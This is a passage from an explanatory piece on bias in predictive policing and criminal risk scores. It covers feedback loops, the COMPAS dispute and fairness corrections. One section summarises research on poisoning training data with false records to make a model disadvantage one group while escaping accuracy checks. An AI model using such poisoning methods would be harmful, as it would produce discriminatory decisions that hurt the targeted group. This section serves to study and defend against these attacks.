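Arrests often enter a risk score twice, as the label (a new arrest) and as a feature (earlier arrests). Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", but they think errors in the features are often easier to deal with.

To see why, suppose the analysts knew of every offence committed this year, so that the label is accurate, but knew of last year's offences only from arrests. In each group, half of last year's 200 offenders offend again, and 100 of the other 800 people offend this year. Anyone arrested last year then has a 50% chance of offending this year, in either group. Among people without an arrest, the chance is 19.1% in group A and 18.1% in group B. It is lower in B because police there catch more offenders, so a clean record is better evidence that someone did not offend last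 year.

A model that doesn't include the group must give everyone with a clean record the same score, 18.6%. The average score is then 19.5% for A and 20.5% for B, although both groups offend at a rate of 20%. If the analysts add the group, the model scores clean records in B lower than clean records in A, and both averages become 20%. So when the label is accurate, including race can remove a bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly argue that a model of violent reoffending that included race might learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants. Some places already do something similar for sex. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for women, who are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records.

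When the label is itself an arrest, adding the group as an input does harm. In the neighbourhood model, it would bring back the original scores of 3% and 6%. Developers therefore need to know which error they have before they decide whether to include race, and with arrest data they usually have both.

Small samples cause a different kind of error. With 1,000 people in group A, chance could easily move the 3% estimate by half a point in either direction. With a million people, chance would move it by less than a fiftieth of a point, but the estimate would still be wrong, at about 3%, because the extra data would come from the same police and have the same skew.

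Samples can also be unrepresentative. Developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System on data from 452 Ohio defendants, and Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts across the country later used it. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. A larger and broader sample makes it less likely that one county's peculiarities will distort the scores, but it does not correct a skew that most of those jurisdictions share.

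### Data poisoning aimed at a group

Nobody in the example so far has tried to make the model unfair, but researchers have also studied what happens when someone does. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) simulated an attacker who wants a model to disadvantage one group, whereas most earlier work on data poisoning concerned attackers who wanted a model to make more mistakes in general. The researchers used records of 6,167 people from the Broward County data, added false records to the training set and retrained the model.

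The false records widened the gap between the groups but affected accuracy less, so someone who checked only accuracy might have missed the attack. The attack also worked when the simulated attacker had no access to the model and practised on a substitute. Without that access, though, the results became erratic once the false records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Some kinds of model were less affected than others.

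In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) tried two further attacks on three data sets, covering credit, drug use and the Broward County defendants. Both attacks increased the disparities between men and women. An existing attack designed only to reduce accuracy was very effective at that but had much less effect on fairness, as Solans and colleagues had also found. General damage to the data therefore doesn't reliably produce a bias against a group, but errors that correlate with group membership do. Arrest records can contain such correlated errors without any attacker.

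Later work suggests that the problem affects a range of models. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, developed an attack that worked on all four types of model they tested, often producing larger disparities than earlier attacks with a similar or slightly greater loss of accuracy. For one simple type, they also proved that an attacker who can add unlimited false records can make the predictions depend only on group membership. They warn that such an attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors how the model treats the affected group.

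Fairness rules built into training are not a reliable defence. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) examined models trained to have similar error rates across groups. Enforcing this requirement more strictly made the models more vulnerable to poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. A model could also meet the requirement on the poisoned data but fail it on clean data.

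These papers are experimental, and none documents an attack on a working police or court system. Unlike the inherited skew, such an attack would be intentional, but the resulting model might be the same. Suppose police had arrested 30 people in each group, and a clerk who disliked group B had then entered 30 false arrests for its members. The model would learn scores of 3% and 6%, as before. To find the clerk's motive, an investigator would have to look at who changed the records and what that person said and did, because inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

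Officers who falsified reports to meet an arrest quota intended the false entries, but they probably gave no thought to a model that someone might later train on them. A designer can also discriminate on purpose without altering the data. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores everyone by postal district alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants in each district default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy people in poorer areas. An inexperienced designer who forgot to include income could build the same model.

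## How predictions create the next round of arrests

The example of groups A and B used a single year of arrests, but in practice developers retrain a model as new records arrive. In place-based forecasting, this can create a feedback loop, because many of the new arrests come from places that police patrolled because of the last forecast. Places without patrols add few arrests, so the data contain little that could correct the forecast.

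The company PredPol published its algorithm, which adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. For each area, the forecast at time t is

crime rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over the crimes recorded there at earlier times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast. The increase fades at a speed set by ω and adds up to θ further crimes over time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) passes on one explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better than crime: seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens. Police officers are only in some places.

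### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to analyse exactly. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, and the mix of colours represents the crime recorded in each district so far. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
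2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The officer finds a crime with probability p(A) when visiting district A and p(B) when visiting district B. The district the officer doesn't visit adds no data. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so a district with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the visits.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on every visit. The first visit is equally likely to go to either district. If it goes to A, A has two of the three balls and a 2/3 chance of the next visit. The chance that the first three visits all go to A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and A then has four of the five balls. B is equally likely to get all three. So after three visits there is a 50% chance that one district has an 80% chance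 of the next visit, although their crime rates are equal.

The mix of colours eventually settles at a random level. A's long-run share is a draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 80 red and 20 black, A's share would usually end between about 72% and 87%. A large initial skew tends to persist. The officer finds crime equally often per visit in both districts, but no amount of further patrolling reveals that they are alike, because the urn doesn't record how many visits it took to find the crimes.

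If one district has even slightly more crime, the long-run result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that when p(A) is 10% and p(B) is 11%, B's share approaches 100%. The reason is easier to see in a faster version with 1,000 patrols per round, in which analysts divide the next round's patrols according to the latest discoveries alone:

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
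|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The second round splits patrols in proportion to crime, 52.4% of which is in B. But B now has more patrols than A, and each one finds more crime, so B's share of the discoveries rises again. Every round multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by another 1.1.

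The original urn changes much more slowly because the old balls stay in it. If it started with 100 balls of each colour, it would typically take something like 300,000 discoveries across the two districts for B to have twice as many balls as A. The process may not reach the end state described in the proof within the life of any police system. A system that drops old records, as PredPol did, can run away sooner.

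### Discounting what heavy patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by adding a step. When the officer finds a crime, draw a second ball, and add the new ball only if the second one has the *other* colour. If s(A) and s(B) are the two districts' current shares of the balls, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

for A: s(A) × p(A) × s(B)

for B: s(B) × p(B) × s(A)

Both contain s(A) × s(B), which cancels when one is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of p(A) to p(B). The new balls therefore arrive in proportion to crime, regardless of where the patrols went.

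Suppose 900 patrols go to A and 100 to B, with the same crime rates as in the table. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The correction keeps 10% of A's crimes (9) and 90% of B's (9.9). B's share of the retained crimes is 52.4%, as it should be. Survey researchers use a similar method when they sample some people more heavily than others. A police department could apply it by filtering the records before they enter the software, without access to the software's code.

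The correction removes only the effect of unequal patrols. If officers find twice as many offences per visit in B, perhaps because people there use drugs outdoors, the corrected urn settles with twice as many balls for B as for the other district, even if both have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries per visit match the true crime rate, and warn that their solution may fail if they don't.

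They also consider crimes that residents report. Suppose residents report crime at the true rates wherever the officer goes, and the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight. A's share of the data, x, then settles where it equals A's share of the new entries:

x = [x × p(A) + p(A)] / [x × p(A) + (1 − x) × p(B) + p(A) + p(B)]

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, A ends up with 46.4% of the patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. With rates of 10% and 20%, it gets 26.8% instead of 33.3%. Reports therefore shrink the distortion a great deal, though Ensign and colleagues stress that they do not remove it. A complete runaway requires that there be no reports at all, which is nearly true of drug possession but far from true of burglary.

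### Oakland and an invented city

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the study that drew wide attention to the loop, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. The estimate combined the national drug survey with a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere in the city, while estimated drug use was fairly even.

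They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the drug records to see which areas it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Targeted policing would have affected Black people at about twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. The algorithm reproduced a skew that was already in the records. This result does not involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols had no effect on the data.

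In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between predicted crime rates in the targeted areas and elsewhere then grew wider than in the first run. The experiment shows that the algorithm can amplify extra discoveries, but it doesn't measure how many a real patrol would make, because the 20% is an assumption.

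Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum answers that the study chose drugs because surveys offered an independent measure of drug use. Lum also concedes that people do not always use drugs where they live, although about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not sale. This limitation weakens the comparison between neighbourhoods more than the demonstration of the loop, which would work even if the estimates of drug use were wrong.

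Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on the same data, using the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents (609 and 379). Estimated drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. In an uncorrected urn that lost 1% of its balls each day, that area's share moved towards 100% over 1,000 days. With the correction, it settled around 56.7%. When PredPol's algorithm was retrained daily on the previous 180 days, the area's share fluctuated wildly between runs. With the correction, it varied around 56.7% but was still noisy.

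*Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes a simulation of two districts with equal crime, one starting with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. Police recorded a third of all crimes, and a police visit made detection five times as likely. When patrols simply followed recorded crime, the 20/80 split persisted. When they followed predictions from naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, the district that started with 80% had every patrol after about 40 weeks.

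Naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one district, even when the two districts started with equal patrols. In ten runs, each district ended up with all the patrols five times, after between 75 and more than 400 weeks. The method had amplified chance differences in the data. When nobody reported crime and offences were easier to see in one district, all the patrols could end up there even though it had less crime.

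The second simulation used an earthquake model and 25 neighbourhoods with equal crime, but the historical records showed 50% more crime in five of them than in the rest. After 365 daily rounds, the predicted rates had risen in those five and fallen elsewhere. The forecasts also exaggerated crime in the top neighbourhoods when the historical records were accurate, so cleaning up old data would not have been enough. Mathematically limiting extreme predictions helped somewhat, and FRA also recommends raising reporting rates and using the correction by Ensign and colleagues. Its simulations were fully automatic, whereas a real commander might notice that one district was getting every patrol and overrule the software.

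### Crimes that victims report

Many forecasting systems rely mainly on crimes that the public reports. A burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so these records depend less directly on where police patrol. The data are still incomplete, because people in some places report less. If one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 30%, while another has 60 and residents report 70%, the records show 30 and 42. Police who followed a forecast based on these records would send more patrols to the district with fewer burglaries.

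Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated predictive policing in Bogotá, Colombia. They generated artificial crimes to match survey figures on how often people in each district were victims, then removed the share that victims there would not have reported. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts with high or medium crime and high reporting. Some residents would therefore get too much policing and others too little.

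That simulation did not include patrols, so its bias comes from the data and does not grow over time. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, added patrols to a simulation based on real crime records from Baltimore. Their assumptions were mostly generous to the police, with each officer in a neighbourhood having a 50% chance of detecting a given crime. In half of their eight scenarios, the public also reported 40% of crimes. Over 300 simulated days, they compared PredPol with ordinary hot spot policing, which sends officers to where recent crime has been densest.

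Both methods showed feedback. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But Semsar and colleagues conclude that its bias grew faster, which could make it worse in the long run. The evidence for this is mixed, since by one measure a version of hot spot policing that used only the past month's data changed fastest in most scenarios. In some cases patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result in Oakland. The direction of the feedback depends on where the records are densest at the start, which can differ between cities and types of crime.

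Analysts could correct for reporting rates if they knew them, but officers might not follow the corrected forecast. In an experiment in *All Cops Are Bayesian*, officers tried to predict which neighbourhood had more crime from crime reports and reporting rates. Their accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when they had to adjust for the rates, and a third of them did not consider the rates at all. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not improve their predictions, because officers who neglected the rates overrode it.

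### The Los Angeles field trial

None of these studies measured what happened when real patrols followed a forecast. The best-known field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles police, which tested an algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013. The test targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. Whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes was decided at random, and officers did not know which had chosen them.

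Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests across each division were also similar. Inside the boxes, however, there were far more arrests on days when the algorithm had chosen them:

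| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, algorithm's boxes | Arrests per reported crime, analyst | Arrests per reported crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The algorithm's North Hollywood figures are adjusted because it was used on fewer days there. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better predictions, because the algorithm's boxes contained more reported crime and arrests per crime were no higher.

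The trial could have detected a large, immediate change in who was arrested when an algorithm replaced an analyst. It was less able to detect a moderate change inside the boxes, where there were few arrests. In Southwest, Black people were 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17, so the result is compatible with no effect or with one that residents would care about.

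The comparison also could not show whether either kind of map was fair. If the analysts' choices and the algorithm's were equally skewed, the racial make-up of arrests would be the same with both kinds of map. Brantingham and colleagues say they did not test whether the arrests themselves were biased, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also a poor test of the feedback loop. The algorithm used reported crimes of types that officers seldom discover on patrol. Each division switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, so any lasting effect on the records could have influenced both maps. The longest test ran for 239 days, and nobody compared a division that had used forecasts for years with one that had not. Brantingham and colleagues limit their favourable conclusion to this kind of system, and say that pessimism may be warranted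 if the inputs are arrests or offences over which police have more discretion. They disclose in the published version that two of the three researchers are co-founders and directors of PredPol.

The field data suggest that patrols may prevent crime, a possibility that the urn and the Oakland simulation leave out. At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts', although the difference was too uncertain to establish that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter burglars, fewer burglaries will be reported in a targeted area and its forecast will fall, which counteracts the loop. But when officers mainly discover offences that nobody would otherwise have reported, patrols increase the number of recorded offences.

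### Where police use forecasting now

It is unclear how many police forces use place-based forecasting in 2026, partly because police and vendors disclose little about it. Baltimore police began using predictive tools around 2018 and, according to Semsar and colleagues, still use them. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a model that predicts knife crime for West Midlands Police, in England, as deployed.

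The fullest account of continental Europe dates from 2022, when FRA reported that the Dutch police were using a system called CAS nationwide. CAS divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and grades each by risk. Precobs, a German program that predicts further burglaries near recent ones, was among the most widely used systems in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The EU has since banned some forms of crime prediction.

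The Dutch government also dropped SyRI, a system that looked for people likely to commit welfare, tax or labour fraud, after a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that it violated the right to privacy. Like the Palantir software that New Orleans cancelled, SyRI singled out people instead of places. Such systems can have feedback loops too, if investigators check only the people a model flags and developers train the next version on the results.

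## Measuring and correcting bias in risk scores

A risk score can count against a defendant the first time a judge reads it, whereas a feedback loop takes many rounds to build up. Much of the research on measuring bias in these scores grew out of a dispute over COMPAS that began in 2016 and was largely about which statistics to use.

### ProPublica and the maker's reply

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS for courts and other justice agencies. The full assessment has 137 items and takes about an hour, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. The items cover topics including criminal history, work, family and attitudes. Most concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The company has published little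 about how it calculates the score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest it is close to a weighted sum.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared COMPAS risk scores with what defendants later did. It opened with two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanours, had tried to take a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

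Two cases cannot establish a pattern, so the journalists also ran a statistical analysis, described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as higher risk.

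| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrests, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score. Among those with new arrests, white defendants were far more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. ProPublica also fitted a regression that adjusted for earlier offences, age, sex and rearrest, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. But the regression sorted ages into only three broad bands. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so part of the 45% may reflect age differences within a band.

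Northpointe based its reply on the last row of the table. In both groups, police later arrested about six in ten of the people who received a medium or high score, so such a score meant roughly the same thing for each group, a property called *predictive parity*. Other critics of the investigation showed that the scores were also calibrated by race. Northpointe also complained that one of the analyses made COMPAS look less accurate than it was. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had included people with a shorter follow-up period because the method allowed it.

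*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found an error in the data. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who were not rearrested and the second only among people who were. But it does change the figures Northpointe relied on. If the error rates stay the same, the share of people with medium or high scores who were rearrested falls from 61% to about 52%.

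### Why the scores could not pass both tests

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. For any group and any cut-off,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that police arrest again. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the same share among people scored high. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

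In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, police arrest 500 again. If the tool has an FNR of 0.4, it scored 60% of those 500, or 300 people, as high risk. If its PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone with a high score, so 500 people had high scores and 200 of them were false positives. Since 500 people had no new arrest, the false positive rate is 200/500, or 0.40.

In a second group of 1,000 people, the base rate is 0.3 and the PPV and FNR are the same. Police arrest 300 people again, of whom 180 had high scores. Those 180 are again 60% of the people with high scores, so the other 120 are false positives. The 700 people who were not arrested again therefore have a false positive rate of 0.17. Nobody treated the groups differently when setting the cut-off, and a high score means the same chance of rearrest in both. At the same PPV, the tool could lower the first group's false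 positive rate to 0.17 only by missing 74% of the people in that group whom police would arrest again.

The base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right. ProPublica measured how often people with no new arrest had been scored as high risk, which is what matters to a defendant who is not going to reoffend. Northpointe measured how often people with a given score were later arrested, because a judge has to use the score before the outcome is known.

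Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of a faulty tool. Suppose a tool gave each person's exact chance of rearrest and flagged everyone above 50%. If one group had more members at 60%, more of its members would be flagged and then, by luck, not rearrested. That group's false positive rate would usually be higher, even though every score was correct.

Not every gap in error rates can be justified by this arithmetic, though. Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but do not guarantee them. In the earlier example, groups A and B offend at the same rate, and most of B lives in the more heavily scored neighbourhood X. A tool that labelled everyone in X high risk would flag 80% of B's non-offenders and 20% of A's. It would still have predictive parity for offences, since 20% of the people it flagged in each group would be offenders. For COMPAS, Fogliato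 and colleagues found that assuming equal true rates of reoffending usually made the gaps in error rates larger.

### Both sides counted rearrests

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by new arrests. If police catch one group's offenders more often, that affects every row of the table, but some rows much more than others.

Suppose a tool flags 60% of the 200 offenders and 20% of the 800 non-offenders in both group A and group B. Police again arrest 15% of A's offenders and 30% of B's, and within each group they arrest flagged and unflagged offenders at the same rate.

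| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, counting offences | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| False negative rate, either way | 40% | 40% |
| PPV, counting offences | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| PPV, counting arrests | 6.4% | 12.9% |

ProPublica's measures give nearly the right result. On Northpointe's measure, predictive value, the tool looks far too harsh on A, because police arrest flagged members of A half as often as flagged members of B. A developer who tried to correct this by flagging fewer people in A or more in B would introduce a bias against B. So if the Broward police caught Black offenders more often than white ones for the same conduct, roughly equal predictive values for rearrest would suggest that COMPAS overstated Black defendants' risk of reoffending.

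Nobody knows whether they did, and the example's assumptions favor ProPublica. Police may well be quicker to catch people with long records, who also tend to have high scores. If so, the error rates would be distorted too.

### A claim that models make the bias worse

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalyze the Broward data with three methods meant to isolate the effect of race on scores. The first, called FACE, reweights people until the Black and non-Black groups have a similar mix of other characteristics. If Black people in the data are younger on average, young Black people count for less and other young people for more. The second, FACT, matches Black people with similar people from other groups and discards those without a good match. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into sets with similar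 characristics, then averages the difference in outcome between Black and non-Black people within those sets.

They found that Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. At one point they call this a gap in "recidivism rate", which would refer to rearrests, but the outcome they analyzed is the COMPAS score from 1 to 10, or a high or low rating based on it. They say this data set does not show who reoffended. The unit is also uncertain. If they used the high or low rating, the estimate means that Black people were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated high, rather than that their scores were 12% to 19% higher.

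All three methods depend on which characteristics the researchers could compare. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables has age, sex, marital status, and legal and custody status, and no count of earlier arrests or convictions. Since COMPAS uses criminal history, some of the gap may come from differences in people's records. That part could still be unfair, because the records may be skewed, but it would not be an effect of race among people with the same record. ProPublica's regression is better evidence about that effect because it included earlier offences.

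They also claim that models amplify the bias in their training data. In the COMPAS ratings, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression, a common and simple type of model, on the same data, and in its predictions the figure was 2.66. Khern-am-nuai also co-wrote a study of US mortgage applications, which found that a model widened the racial gap in past decisions by more than 13%.

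The Broward records cannot be COMPAS's "training dataset", as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call them, because COMPAS predates the scores in them, which are from 2013 and 2014. COMPAS was originally developed in 1996 according to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, or in 2004 according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance. ProPublica released the tool's output, so the comparison shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS was more skewed than COMPAS. It does not show that COMPAS was more skewed than the arrest data its developers used, which nobody in this debate has. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that they tested a common type of model and not COMPAS itself, but they infer that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much.

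They attribute the amplification to the pursuit of accuracy, which leads a model to treat traits correlated with being Black as signs of risk. Rounding probabilities to a single rating may explain part of it. Suppose COMPAS rated 60% of one group and 40% of another high risk, and a model predicted those ratings using only each person's group. If the model had to output only the likelier rating, it would rate everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second. If it reported probabilities instead, it would give 60% and 40%, leaving the gap unchanged, just as the model trained on A and B gave their exact arrest rates of 3% and 6%. Whether a model amplifies a skew may thus depend on how its developers turn probabilities into ratings.

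### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Developers can train a model under a *fairness constraint*, a rule that its ratings or errors must be similar across groups. Critics object that this makes predictions less accurate, so courts release more people who are dangerous. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the model becomes less accurate at predicting rearrest, while the public cares about offending. If arrests overstate one group's offending, a model that is worse at predicting arrests may be better at predicting offences.

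This is correct for groups A and B. Giving everyone the same score of 4.5% predicts arrests slightly worse than scores of 3% and 6%, but it predicts offences slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.1840 against 0.1843. Suppose instead that police caught 15% of offenders in both groups, and that B had 400 offenders. The records would again show 30 arrests in A and 60 in B, but the equal scores would now be worse at predicting offences as well (0.2750 against 0.2723). The argument therefore depends on what share of offenders police catch in each group, which the arrest records do not show.

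Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no measure of actual offending, and they concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little. Their evidence that arrests overstate Black people's offending is strongest for drugs, where they cite figures that Black people make up 29% of arrests and 12.5% of users. They extend the claim to violence, but this is hard to reconcile with the police data from 16 states, where Black offenders were less likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony, so drug arrests affect it, but it is hard to say how much.

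Corbett-Davies and Goel argue against constraints that equalise error rates. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everybody. They argue that when risk really differs between groups, equalising error rates means deliberately rating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of the other as low-risk, which can harm both groups. An earlier paper by Corbett-Davies, Goel and other co-authors described the harm in terms of public safety.

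Corbett-Davies and Goel agree with Cofone and Khern-am-nuai that arrest data can overstate the risk of minority defendants, and they see no easy solution. They argue for a single cut-off on the assumption that the risk estimates are sound. When the label is biased, people with equal scores are not equally risky, so a single cut-off holds them to different standards of risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right to stress this problem. However, a fairness constraint makes ratings or error rates more equal across groups, and nothing ensures that the size of this adjustment matches the size of the error in the arrest data.

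In their own experiment, they first required a model to rate equal shares of each group low risk, a rule known as *demographic parity*, and checked the ratings against rearrests. Without the rule, the model rated 218 of 621 Black people and 82 of 623 others high risk. With it, the model made the shares nearly equal by rating almost nobody high risk, only 14 Black people and 9 others. It missed 250 of the 262 Black people whom police arrested again. (The paper calls these misses "false positives", the reverse of the usual meaning.) Its ratings of Black people were right 59.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% if it had rated everyone low risk.

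A second constraint, which aimed at equal error rates, did better. Among people with no new arrest, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others, while overall accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by about a percentage point or less. But this model also rated far fewer people high risk, 156 Black people instead of 296, and missed many more rearrests in both groups. A fairer test would have kept the total number of high ratings constant, to separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of giving fewer high ratings.

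Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make an argument that does not depend on label bias. They cite work by Emily Black and colleagues on *model multiplicity*, the finding that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. Some of these will have smaller disparities than others, so a developer who looks for them may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, even as conventionally measured.

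### What each correction would do for groups A and B

The simplest correction is to drop race from the inputs. For A and B, this only narrows the gap in average scores from 3 points to 1.08. COMPAS already omits race, so this correction would not change its scores.

Developers can also *reweight* the training records. A common method gives more weight to outcomes that are rarer in a group than in the data as a whole. Each arrest in A would count as 1.5 arrests and each arrest in B as 0.75, so that both groups appear to have 45. A model trained on these records would give residents of both neighbourhoods a risk score of 4.5%. This removes the bias only because A and B offend equally. If B had twice as many offenders, the same weights would hide a real difference.

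Analysts who knew the arrest rates could correct the scores by counting each arrest in A as 1/0.15 offences and each arrest in B as 1/0.30. Both groups would then get the true figure of 20%. An error in the rates would distort the scores. If the analysts thought police caught 22.5% of B's offenders instead of 30%, B's score would be 26.7%.

Constraining error rates would stop a tool from labelling everyone in neighbourhood X high risk. The tool would have to ignore neighbourhood or use different rules for the two groups. Ignoring neighbourhood loses no useful information in this example, because where people live has no bearing on whether they offend. Real features usually carry some information about offending, so developers have to choose between losing that information and treating the groups differently.

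*Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (Purves and Davis, 2023) compares two ways of treating Black and white defendants differently. One sets separate cut-offs, for example calling white defendants high risk from a score of 6 and Black defendants from 8. The other uses separate "tracks", in which the same fact carries a different weight for each group. In the paper's example, a drug conviction adds two points for a white defendant and one for a Black defendant, because police target Black people for drug arrests. If the cut-off is 10 and two defendants each have two drug convictions and six points from other features, the white defendant scores 10 and is rated high risk, while the Black defendant scores 8 and is not.

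Purves and Davis argue that separate cut-offs put all white defendants at a disadvantage from the start, whereas separate tracks can in principle benefit both groups, although some people in each will do worse. They cite a study by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which giving algorithms access to race reduced the imbalance in error rates and preserved predictive power. Tracks would not help A and B if a training program chose the weights from rearrests, because the program would produce the same scores of 3% and 6% again. A person would have to set the lighter weight by hand, using evidence from outside the records. US law may restrict both separate cut-offs and separate tracks.

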